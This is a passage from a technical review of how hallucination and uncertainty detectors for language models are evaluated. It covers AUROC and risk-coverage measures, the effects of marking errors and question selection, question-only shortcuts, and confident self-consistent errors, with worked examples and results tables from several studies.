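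The simplest remedy is to mark refusals separately, as Wei and colleagues did in SimpleQA with the "not attempted" category. A tester can then compute AUROC on the attempted answers and report the refusal rate beside it. Comparisons between models remain imperfect, because if one model refuses the hardest questions and another attempts everything, their detectors are scored on different sets of questions.

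### Measures of detection and selective answering

To illustrate the usual measures, suppose a detector gives four answers uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first and third answers are wrong.

AUROC considers every pair of one wrong and one correct answer:

AUROC = P(wrong answer scores higher) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

The wrong answer scores higher in three of these four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. The rule for equal scores matters for discrete semantic entropy because many answers can share a score of exactly zero. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve" because it also equals the area under a curve that plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of correct answers flagged at every possible threshold.

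The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) uses precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall, the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. If two of four answers are wrong and the detector ranks them first and third, flagging only the top answer gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to catch the second wrong answer also flags a correct one, so precision falls to 0.67 as recall reaches 1. Averaging the precision at each wrong answer, a common way to compute the area, gives 0.83. A detector that scored answers at random would be expected to get about 0.5, the error rate.

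The risk-coverage curve describes selective answering. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. If the system answers only the question with the lowest score, coverage is 25% and risk is zero. As it answers the others in order of increasing score, risk becomes 50%, 33% and then 50%. The average of the four risks, which is the area under the curve, is 0.33. A perfect ranking would put both correct answers first, giving an area of 0.21. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, report the difference between these two areas, which is about 0.13 here and would be zero for a perfect detector.

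None of these measures requires choosing a threshold in advance, but a deployed system needs one. The error at a target risk tests that choice. For a target such as 10% errors, Phillips and colleagues take the highest threshold that meets the target on one set of marked answers, apply it to a separate test set, and record how far the resulting error rate is from 10%. A system with a lower error rate than its target also counts as inaccurate. They average these distances over targets from 5% to 30%. The estimates are rough when test sets are small. Phillips and colleagues had about 150 test answers per model and question set, and if a system answers 80 of them, one more error raises the measured risk by 1.25 percentage points.

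### The effect of the error rate

A detector that looks good on hard questions can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and the detector flags 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones.

| | 500 answers wrong | 50 answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 400 | 40 |
| Correct answers flagged | 100 | 190 |
| Precision | 80% | 17% |
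| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUPRC | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Error rate among answers not flagged | 20% | 1.3% |

AUROC stays the same because it depends only on how the scores are distributed within each group, not on the size of the groups. Precision and AUPRC fall because correct answers now greatly outnumber wrong ones. In the second case, the detector still reduces the error rate from 5% to 1.3%, but the system has to withhold 230 answers to do so, and 190 of those were correct.

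AUPRCs from models with different error rates are therefore hard to compare. In Phillips and colleagues' experiments on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had similar AUROCs for Ministral 8B (0.823) and Qwen3 4B (0.844), but its AUPRCs were 0.648 and 0.800. Most of the AUPRC gap probably reflects the error rates, which were 28.5% for Ministral and 47.7% for Qwen.

In practice, AUROC can still change with the error rate, partly because marking mistakes distort it more when wrong answers are rare. Suppose a judge is right about 95.3% of both correct and wrong answers. If half of the answers are wrong, the formula for random marking errors gives a measured AUROC of 0.77 for a true AUROC of 0.80. If only 5% are wrong, then in every 1,000 answers the judge marks about 45 of the 950 correct answers as wrong, along with about 48 of the 50 wrong ones. Nearly half of the answers marked wrong are then correct,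 and the measured AUROC drops to about 0.65. A judge that is accurate enough for testing a detector on weak models may therefore not be accurate enough for strong ones.

### Two results for the same model

Phillips and colleagues (2026) and Mittal and Mittal (2026) report very different results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on closed-book TriviaQA. Mittal and Mittal's paper, *Does the Ranking Hold?*, audits detectors for models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. They ran the audit on a single graphics processor.

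| | Phillips and colleagues | Mittal and Mittal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.2% | 6.0% |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.884 | 0.691 |
| Test answers | About 150 | 200 |
| Marking | Language model as judge | Exact match, with word overlap as a fallback |
| Main answer | Temperature 0.1 | Most probable token at each step |
| Samples | 10 at temperature 1 | 5, temperature not stated |
| Precision of the parameters | Not stated | 4-bit |
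| Prompt | Not printed | Not printed |

Chance cannot explain the difference in accuracy. A model that is right 64.2% of the time would get about 128 of 200 questions right, give or take 7, but there were only 12 correct answers in the audit. The number of samples cannot explain the difference either, because accuracy depends only on the main answer, which was produced in nearly the same way both times.

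Marking could account for much of the gap, but only if the model in the audit often answered in sentences. Switching from Rouge-L to a judge changed accuracy by 36 percentage points for Mistral 7B without worked examples, but by only 6 for Llama 3.1 8B with examples. The audit paper gives neither its prompt nor the overlap threshold of its fallback rule, so we cannot tell which case is closer to the audit. The 4-bit format, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory, could also have reduced accuracy. Mittal and Mittal did not run the model at full precision or mark its answers with a judge, so their results cannot separate these causes. They plan to add a judge and test the effect of the 4-bit format.

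They attribute the 6.0% accuracy on TriviaQA to the model's small size, which is unconvincing because Phillips and colleagues measured 64.2% for the same model. On TruthfulQA, they compared their result with published accuracies, which they cite as below 30% for models of this size. Their word-overlap rule had marked about 60% of answers correct, so they concluded that the rule was faulty and blamed it for detector AUROCs of only 0.46 to 0.59. They may be right, although TruthfulQA's questions invite confident errors that would defeat many detectors under any rule. The same comparison with published accuracy would have raised doubts about the TriviaQA result.

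The two AUROCs are less clearly in conflict. By repeatedly resampling the questions, Mittal and Mittal obtained a 95% interval of 0.499 to 0.859 for semantic entropy, and the lower end is no better than chance. Phillips and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.027 for their 0.884, so the two results differ by about two standard errors. Random marking errors could also produce a gap this large. If the model in the audit had really been right 64.2% of the time, about 62% of the answers marked wrong would have been correct, and a true AUROC of 0.884 would have been measured as about 0.65. But in the same audit, semantic entropy reached 0.892 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had only 2.5% of its answers marked correct. Random errors on that scale should have lowered this figure too, so the cause of the discrepancy remains unknown.

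The audit's main conclusion, that detector rankings do not transfer between models, also depends on very few answers. The Llama model gave 12 correct answers, so each accounts for a twelfth of the pairs in the AUROC, and moving one from the lowest uncertainty score to the highest would lower the AUROC by 0.083. The three lowest-scoring detectors were only 0.032 apart: semantic entropy at 0.691, a token-probability score at 0.718 and SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between samples, at 0.723. Lexical agreement scored highest at 0.836, but moving two correct answers could erase its lead. The Qwen model gave only five correct answers, each accounting for 0.2 of the AUROC, and all four detectors scored between 0.856 and 0.892.

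Semantic entropy came last for Llama and first for Qwen. Mittal and Mittal call the ranking inverted, with a rank correlation of −0.80, but two random orderings of four detectors have a correlation that low or lower one time in six. They acknowledge the small number of correct answers and present the result as a counterexample rather than a general finding, but it is weak even as a counterexample. By comparison, the test set used by Phillips and colleagues contained roughly 97 correct and 54 wrong answers for this model, so no single answer could change the AUROC by more than about 0.02.

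## Choosing the questions: how results differ between question sets and question types

A detector's AUROC can change greatly with the questions, even when the model and the marking rule stay the same. Phillips and colleagues tested semantic entropy on TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions converted to require written answers. The table gives the AUROC, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

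| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 (64.2%) | 0.737 (48.3%) | 0.688 (22.0%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 (52.3%) | 0.717 (40.4%) | 0.648 (23.3%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 (55.6%) | 0.777 (36.4%) | 0.701 (17.3%) |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 (71.5%) | 0.811 (50.3%) | 0.772 (23.3%) |

Averaged over the four models, AUROC falls from 0.826 on TriviaQA to 0.702 on MedicalQA, but the fall is clear for only two of them. It is about 0.20 for Llama and Qwen, which is more than three standard errors. It is about 0.05 for Gemma and Ministral, which is less than one standard error and could easily be chance.

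The table cannot show what causes the fall, because the subject, the difficulty and the form of the answers all change at once. Between TriviaQA and MedicalQA, the subject changes from general knowledge to medicine, average accuracy drops from 61% to 21%, and the answers are no longer mostly titles of Wikipedia articles.

The difference is much larger for selective answering. When Phillips and colleagues tuned semantic entropy to target error rates between 5% and 30%, the error rate missed the target by an average of 8 percentage points on TriviaQA and 41 on MedicalQA. Part of the MedicalQA figure comes from cases where the system could not meet the target however few questions it answered, for which they used the model's full error rate.

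The order of the question sets can also depend on the detector and the model. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, tested many scores on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and SimpleQA. These are the AUROCs of the best score of each kind:

| Model | Token probabilities, HotpotQA | Token probabilities, SimpleQA | Repeated samples, HotpotQA | Repeated samples, SimpleQA |
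|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.769 | 0.611 | 0.828 | 0.816 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.736 | 0.542 | 0.766 | 0.845 |
| GPT-4o | 0.732 | 0.842 | 0.704 | 0.840 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.748 | 0.781 | 0.747 | 0.778 |

When detectors use only token probabilities, errors on SimpleQA are harder to detect than errors on HotpotQA for the Gemini models and easier for the GPT models. When they use repeated samples, errors on SimpleQA are easier to detect for three of the four models and about as easy for the other. Calling a question set easy or hard for detectors in general therefore makes little sense. Looking at one property of the questions at a time is more informative, although few experiments do this cleanly.

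### Rare and well-known facts

Well-known facts usually appear many times in a model's training data, while rare facts appear only a few times. The model should therefore spread its probability more widely over possible answers when a question is about a rare fact, which should make errors on these questions easier to detect.

Some evidence from models' internal activations supports this. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted LLaMA-3-8B's answers by how often people read the subject's Wikipedia page. For the least-read subjects, 5% of answers were correct, 94% were errors in which the model represented the subject only weakly, and 1% were errors whose activations resembled those of correct answers. For the most-read subjects, the figures were 52%, 34% and 14%. Errors of the last type therefore made up about 1% of errors on the least-read subjects but 29% on the most-read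 ones. Errors on popular subjects should therefore be harder to separate from correct answers with a probe.

A model can assign very high probability to a wrong answer about an obscure subject. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers to which Mistral-7B gave a probability of at least 0.95, and ranked all possible tokens by their probability of starting the answer. The first token of the true answer had a median rank of 6 on TriviaQA and 42 on PopQA, which covers many obscure facts. The true answer was not a close alternative in these cases, and for about a third of the PopQA errors its first token was not among the top 100.

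Results also vary with the popularity of the answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) used multiple-choice questions and grouped the results by how popular the chosen option was. Accuracy fell from 45% when the models chose an obscure option to 3% when they chose a popular one, but confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 in every group, so it was almost useless for telling the groups apart. The size of the fall depends on how the researchers chose the wrong options, so these figures don't show the error rate for popular answers in general.

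Whether obscure subjects produce more errors depends on the model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured precision, the share of a model's statements that are correct, for subjects grouped by popularity (few, some or many entries in Wikidata). From the least to the most popular group, precision rose from 0.37 to 0.48 for DeepSeek V3.2 but fell from 0.69 to 0.62 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 recalled more about popular subjects, but a larger share of its statements about them was wrong.

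How well known a person is may have only a small effect on AUROC itself. *SpanUQ* (2026) describes a trained detector for long biographies, and its AUROC was less than 0.02 lower for little-known people than for famous ones. But the test set was balanced to contain equal numbers of more and less uncertain passages, which removed much of the natural difference between the two groups. In the unbalanced training data, average uncertainty was 0.48 for little-known people and 0.16 for famous ones. None of these results is an AUROC for short questions that differ only in how well known the fact is.

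### Dates, numbers and comparisons

Wrong numbers should be easy to detect when many values are plausible. If a model picks at random among k equally likely values, two samples agree with probability 1/k. That is 2% for a year within a fifty-year period, but 25% for the number of acts in a ballet if two, three, four and five are equally likely. Numerical questions with few plausible answers should therefore produce more errors that repeat across samples.

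Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, tested an old OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. They asked each question twice, first normally and then with a phrase such as "It must be" at the start of the answer. They remark that most wrong answers to numerical questions changed, but give no separate figures for those questions. Across all their HotpotQA questions, 67% of wrong answers changed after "It must be", so the remark does not show that numbers behave differently from names. A controlled test would ask for both the year and the place of the same events. Dates can also cause false alarms, as in the BSkyB example.

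Comparison questions offer two options, as in "Who was born first, Kiefer Sutherland or Christian Slater?" A model can be right half the time by guessing, so Joo and colleagues excluded such questions.

Suppose a model knows the answers to half of a set of comparison questions and guesses on the rest, and a detector identifies the guesses perfectly. Of every 100 answers, 50 are known and correct, 25 are lucky guesses and 25 are wrong guesses. The detector gives the wrong guesses a higher score than the known answers but the same score as the lucky guesses, so its AUROC is 0.83. If the model guessed on 80% of the questions, the AUROC would drop to 0.67. On open questions, where a guess is almost never right, the same detector would score close to 1.

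Comparison questions also have a lower maximum entropy. When ten samples split evenly between two options, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. On an open question, ten samples that fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 have an entropy of 0.90 nats. A system with one threshold for all questions could therefore accept a guess between two names while rejecting an answer that most of the samples support.

### Several valid answers and faulty questions

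If a model considers a question's N valid answers equally likely, each has a probability of 1/N and the entropy is ln N. With five valid answers, the entropy is 1.61 nats, the same as if the model were guessing evenly among five wrong answers.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured this effect with the best-controlled comparison of question types described here. They took 539 questions from *MAQA*, a collection of questions with lists of correct answers, and had GPT-5 write three versions of each, which people then checked. The first version has a single valid answer. The second accepts any answer from the list, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a key detail, so the only correct response is to ask for clarification.

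*MAQA* (2024) asks for all valid answers and mainly measures the share of the model's answers that are on the list. Asking for only one answer makes the format match the single-answer version. Accuracy was also similar on the two versions, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the results.

They evaluated the scores with the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much accuracy improves as a system rejects the most uncertain answers, up to 75% of them. Random rejection scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1, so the figures are not comparable with AUROCs. These are averages over five models from 8B to 70B, including GPT-4.1, whose size is not public:

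| Uncertainty score | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Plain entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |

All 16 detection scores tested performed worse when several answers were valid. Stated confidence fell from second place to last, mostly because of particular models. It collapsed for Llama 3.3 70B but remained competitive for GPT-4.1. Semantic entropy rose from sixth place to first, although its performance dropped by more than a quarter. A set like NQ-Open, which contains some questions with several valid answers, can therefore change the ranking of detectors as well as their measured performance.

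When a question was ambiguous, the models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one interpretation and answered it, often with less uncertainty than in their ordinary wrong answers. A detector that relies on disagreement between samples misses these errors because the samples agree on an interpretation that the user may not have meant.

A question can also be faulty because its premise is false. *DecoPrompt* (2024) gives examples in which Llama2-13b-chat could name a book's author when asked directly, but struggled when the question credited the book to another celebrity. Missing knowledge therefore cannot explain the error. If the model answers every time as though the premise were true, its samples may agree with each other despite being wrong.

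*Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024) nevertheless found that models were more uncertain when they gave wrong answers to such questions. At least one of its measures is biased towards this conclusion. That measure puts all the correct samples in one group but gives each wrong sample its own group, so ten identical wrong answers would count as ten different meanings. Computing it also requires labels for which samples are wrong, which would not be available to a detector in use. Neither result shows how AUROC differs between true-premise and false-premise versions of the same question.

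### Several-step questions, arithmetic and subject

The HotpotQA question about Mother Love Bone requires two facts, the name of the member who died and the name of his earlier band. If the model picks the wrong person but reliably recalls that person's earlier band, it may assign high probability to a wrong final answer. If its probability is spread across several people, its answers should vary. A short answer does not show which step caused the uncertainty.

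The experiment by Joo and colleagues allows a rough comparison between two-step and one-step questions. "It must be" changed 17% of correct answers and 67% of wrong ones on HotpotQA, compared with 11% and 59% on NQ-Open. Treating any change as a warning gives AUROCs of about 0.75 on HotpotQA and 0.74 on NQ-Open. Needing two facts made no visible difference, at least for this old model and simple detector, but the sets also differ in other ways.

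Arithmetic differs from recall because a model can work out an answer that it has never seen. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, compared it with other subjects on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. The uncertainty score was the entropy of the token probabilities when the model named its option. They also had a 123B Mistral model judge whether each question required complex reasoning. Some of the AUROCs were:

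| Questions | Phi-4 | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Philosophy | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| No complex reasoning | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Complex reasoning | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy works well when a question needs knowledge and poorly when it needs reasoning. The last two rows support this, but the differences are only 0.03 to 0.07, too small to explain the gaps between subjects, which reach 0.23 for Phi-4. Philosophy had the smallest share of questions needing complex reasoning, about half, yet its AUROC was well below that of biology for every model. Law depends heavily on knowledge but came last of the 14 subjects for Phi-4 and Qwen 1.5B, and second to last for Qwen 72B. The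 wording of the questions or the quality of the wrong options may matter more.

The results may also be weak evidence about closed-book questions with free answers. In a multiple-choice test, the model does not have to produce the answer, and the entropy covers only its choice of an option number. Chauhan and colleagues found no general weakness on maths problems without options. Each model's best score had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.86 on BigMath, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 on HotpotQA.

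For Gemini 2.5 Flash on another maths set, OpenR1-Math, detectors that used only token probabilities or only samples scored below 0.70. The best detector scored 0.861, so it must have used the model's judgement of its own answer or combined samples with probabilities. Self-judgement is a plausible explanation because a model can check a calculation by repeating it, which it cannot do with someone's birthplace.

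### How selecting questions changes the result

Researchers usually discard some questions before a test, and the criterion they use affects the AUROC. The effect can be particularly strong when they keep only questions that a model has already failed.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions, is confidently wrong on 100, and guesses on 400, with a 50% chance of being right each time. A detector gives guesses a high score and everything else a low one. The researchers ask every question once, then have the model answer the 300 it got wrong again and test the detector only on those new answers.

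| Answers in the test | All 1,000 questions | The 300 failed before |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, low score | 500 | 0 |
| Correct, high score | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong, low score | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong, high score | 200 | 100 |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.25 |

This selection removes the questions the model reliably answers correctly and keeps all those it confidently gets wrong. The remaining correct answers are lucky guesses, so the detector does worse than chance even though neither the detector nor the model has changed.

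SimpleQA carries some of this risk, since Wei and colleagues collected its questions adversarially against GPT-4. The risk should be greatest for GPT-4 and closely related models, because a different model may firmly know some of the facts that GPT-4 got wrong. However, there is no sign of a collapse for GPT-4o, whose best sampling score was 0.840 on SimpleQA and 0.704 on HotpotQA. The requirement that each question have a single, indisputable answer may have helped by removing harmless variation. The two selection rules would then have opposite effects on the scores, which we cannot separate using the published AUROCs.

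Other filters tend to make detection look easier. Joo and colleagues removed comparison questions, which eliminates many lucky guesses. They also removed questions whose answers change over time, such as the current version of a phone's software. Both choices are reasonable for studying a model's factual knowledge, but users ask both kinds of question.

### Mixing easy and hard questions

Even without filtering, the mixture of questions can produce a high AUROC. Suppose a set contains 100 questions of an easy type, of which the model answers 10% wrong, and 100 of a hard type, of which it answers 90% wrong. A detector gives every easy question a score of 0 and every hard question a score of 1. All scores within each type are equal, so the AUROC on either type alone is 0.50.

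In the whole set, hard questions account for 90 of the 100 wrong answers, and easy questions account for 90 of the 100 correct ones. A random wrong answer scores higher than a random correct answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With probability 0.18, both answers come from the same question type and their scores tie. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, even though the detector gives correct and wrong answers to hard questions the same score.

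For a detector that only identifies the type, the calculation simplifies to

pooled AUROC = (w + c) / 2

where w is the share of wrong answers that belong to the hard type and c is the share of correct answers that belong to the easy type. With more ordinary error rates of 30% and 60% and types of equal size, w is 0.67, c is 0.64 and the AUROC is 0.65. This is not far below some published results for real detectors.

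Mixing question types can also make a good detector look worse. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions with one valid answer and questions with several, and half of the answers to each type are wrong. For questions with one valid answer, the detector gives correct answers a score of 0 and wrong answers a score of 1. For questions with several, it gives correct answers 2 and wrong answers 3, because the samples vary more. The AUROC is 1 within each type but 0.75 when the types are mixed, because correct answers to the second type score higher than wrong answers to the first. Testers can avoid both problems by computing AUROC only from pairs of answers to the same type of question, if they know which types matter.

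Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, estimated the effect without listing the types. They used Sentence-BERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into a vector, and trained a classifier to predict from this vector whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier receives no information about LLaMA's internal states, so it can succeed only by using the question's subject, form or wording.

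A detector that used only the question had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.83 on five short-answer sets. Seo and colleagues compared it with a probe that reads LLaMA's activations just before it answers. They also tested a simple confidence score based on the probabilities of the first answer token, after instructing the model to answer in one word. For three of the sets, they then removed two-option questions, used different subjects for training and testing, or did both.

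| Question set | Question only | Probe | One-word confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.692 |
| ParaRel, new subjects in the test | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.731 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.777 |
| HotpotQA, no two-option questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.738 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.721 |
| Mintaka, no two-option questions | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.720 |
| Mintaka, no two-option questions and new subjects | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.755 |

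The ParaRel results show most clearly that a probe can score well largely by recognising the subject of a question. The probe scores 0.888, but the question alone gives 0.826. LLaMA's error rate on this set varies so much by subject that recognising the subject can predict errors almost as well. When the test contains only new subjects, the probe's score drops by 0.185 and falls below that of the confidence score, which has almost no way to learn subjects.

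Incomplete lists of reference answers create another shortcut. If the only reference answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field is "physics", the correct answer "mathematics" is marked wrong. A classifier can learn that answers to such questions are often marked wrong without learning anything about which facts the model has stored.

Seo and colleagues subtract the question-only AUROC from the probe's AUROC to estimate how much the probe learns about the model itself. For ParaRel, the difference is 0.06 originally and 0.13 with new subjects. This is only a rough guide because AUROCs cannot simply be added. Combining two useless detectors, each with an AUROC of 0.50, does not give an AUROC of 1. Relying on the question is sometimes reasonable. If a company's users keep asking the same mixture of questions, knowing that its model is weak on tax law helps to predict errors. It is a problem when the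 mixture changes, or when a researcher presents the result as evidence of self-knowledge in the model.

### Trained detectors on new question sets

A detector trained on answers marked right or wrong can learn patterns specific to one question set. In the 2024 comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, the probe did much worse on average than semantic entropy, but that average does not show how much of the gap came from moving to new questions and how much from the probe's other weaknesses.

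More recent probes appear to perform better, but they are often tested on questions similar to those they were trained on. Phillips and colleagues trained a probe on 70% of the questions in each set and tested it on another 15% of the same set. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, the probe scored 0.888, compared with 0.844 for semantic entropy. It uses the activations at the last token before the answer begins, so it can use the same shortcuts as the probe in the ParaRel experiment. It might not outperform semantic entropy on questions about new subjects.

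Chauhan and colleagues tested trained detectors that do not read activations on unfamiliar question sets. For short answers, a classifier combines up to 17 uncertainty scores, including token probabilities, agreement between samples and the model's judgement of its own answer. They trained it on 70% of the marked answers from one question set, then tested it on other questions from that set and on a related set. For factual questions, the two sets were HotpotQA and SimpleQA. They also tested pairs of maths, programming and long-answer sets.

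Training on the related set lowered the classifier's AUROC by at most 0.03, and in 13 of 28 cases did not lower it at all. The classifier still beat the best single score on the new set in 23 cases, tied with it in two and fell slightly short in three. One of those three was SimpleQA with GPT-4o mini, where the classifier scored 0.77 after training on HotpotQA, against 0.78 for the best single score. Only eight of the 28 cases involve short factual answers, so there is less evidence about closed-book questions than 28 cases would provide.

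Chauhan and colleagues used the test answers to pick the best single score, which a real user could not do. They also reported the best of four ways to combine the scores, chosen separately for each condition. Both sides of the comparison therefore get some help from hindsight, which makes the margins less certain than they look, although the small loss on new sets appears in every group of tasks.

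The contrast with the ParaRel probe makes sense because the combined detector has far less opportunity to learn that questions about a particular subject tend to go wrong. It receives only a handful of uncertainty measures, whereas an activation vector in LLaMA-3-8B contains 4,096 numbers that describe the question's subject, among other things. But the tests also differed in difficulty. HotpotQA and SimpleQA both contain general-knowledge questions, and Chauhan and colleagues did not train and test on different subjects or on different models' answers. They warn that the losses could be much larger in those cases.

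Their transfer results also show only how well a detector ranks answers. If every score rose by 0.2 on a new question set, AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold chosen on the old set would reject far more answers. Anyone who uses a trained detector on new questions therefore needs some marked answers to those questions to reset the threshold.

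## Checking for wrong answers given with confidence

Resetting a detector's threshold does not help with a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample. Suppose a model names the right capital of one country with probability 0.99 and the wrong capital of another with the same probability. For each question, there is about a 90% chance that ten samples will all give that answer. Drawing more samples would estimate the 0.99 more precisely, but it would not separate the right answer from the wrong one. Sampling measures only how the model spreads its probability across answers, which is the same for both questions.

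Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly detectors do on such errors. They tested four models of 7B to 14B on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. For each wrong answer they drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5, and they called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They then scored each detector twice, once with only self-consistent errors as the wrong answers and once with only the other errors. These are the average AUROCs over the eight pairings of model and question set:

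| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The result in the first row follows almost by definition. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the model's sampled answers agreed, so semantic entropy should be about zero for all of them. Correct answers cannot score lower than that, so the AUROC is 0.5 or slightly below. The probe results are more informative because selecting errors this way does not guarantee that a probe will fail. Probes were less accurate on self-consistent errors but remained well above chance.

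### Where confident errors could come from

Some confident errors may come from falsehoods a model learned from its training text, such as popular misconceptions, but this is still conjecture as a general explanation. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data, or biases from later supervised training, as causes, but tested neither. One of their results counts somewhat against widespread misconceptions as the main cause. Models that learn from similar web text should share many misconceptions, yet Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent one. However, the Llama model is much larger and may know more of the answers. A better test would plant false statements in a model's training text and check whether the model repeats them in every sample.

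Simhi and colleagues have shown that a model may also recall a fact under some prompt wordings but not others. For example, Llama 3.1 8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under a plain prompt, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt began with an instruction to be truthful and accurate. It is not known why the wording matters.

A third possibility is that later training narrows the distribution of answers. Developers usually take a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it on example answers and often on people's preferences between answers. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) repeatedly sampled answers to TruthfulQA questions from two versions of Qwen3-14B. All the samples fell into one group for 1.0% of the questions with the base model and 28.5% with the instruction-trained version. Simhi and colleagues saw a similar shift in Mistral 7B. In the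 base model, about 20% of the wrong answers they examined had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-trained version, about the same share had a probability of at least 0.9.

The evidence is thin for Liu's claim that preference training causes the narrowing. In a series of models built on Mistral 7B, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group rose from 0.0% to 1.5% after training on example answers, and to 4.0% after preference training. These increases are far too small to explain Qwen's 28.5%. Tulu-3, which also had preference training, reached only 0.5%. Liu also grouped answers by the pairs of neighbouring words they shared, so part of the difference between the Qwen versions may be in wording rather than meaning. Later training does seem to narrow some models' answers, by an amount that depends on the developer's method. But it narrows correct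 answers too, and these results don't show what share of confident errors it causes.

### Misconception questions

If models repeat popular falsehoods, TruthfulQA should be a hard test for detectors that rely on sampling. Liu's main experiment used 790 of its questions and grouped sampled answers by shared words. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 only reduced this to 38%. When Liu grouped answers by vector similarity instead, the share was 79%, although that method can merge answers that conflict.

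Any score that depends on disagreement between samples is the same for all of these questions, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.50. The average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which does not need disagreement, reached 0.60, which is still weak, and only 0.52 over the whole set. In 12 of the 24 question categories that Liu compared, this entropy was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Semantic entropy with entailment-based grouping scored between 0.50 and 0.51 on 200 of the questions with each of three entailment models.

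These results fit the idea that models repeat misconceptions, but they do not establish it. The 40% includes correct answers that the model gave ten times. The marks are also doubtful, because Liu compared the language model judge's marks with TruthfulQA's reference answers and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.487 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Marking errors may therefore explain part of the low AUROCs. Liu cites a published AUROC of 0.899 on TruthfulQA for HalluShift, a detector that reads activations. The model and the marking may differ, but the figure suggests that errors on these questions are detectable in principle.

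### Errors made despite knowledge

Simhi and colleagues tried to separate errors due to missing knowledge from errors on questions that the model can answer. They asked each of three models every question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt. The model chose the most probable token at each step for one answer, and they sampled the other five at a temperature of 0.5. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

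| Model and question set | Correct six times | Correct one to five times | Never correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 66.0% | 3.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 67.1% | 3.8% | 29.1% |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 64.6% | 3.6% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 30.8% | 4.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Natural Questions | 34.5% | 5.3% | 60.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 31.1% | 4.7% | 64.2% |

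They treat the last column as errors without knowledge. It does not count confident errors, because six wrong answers can all be different.

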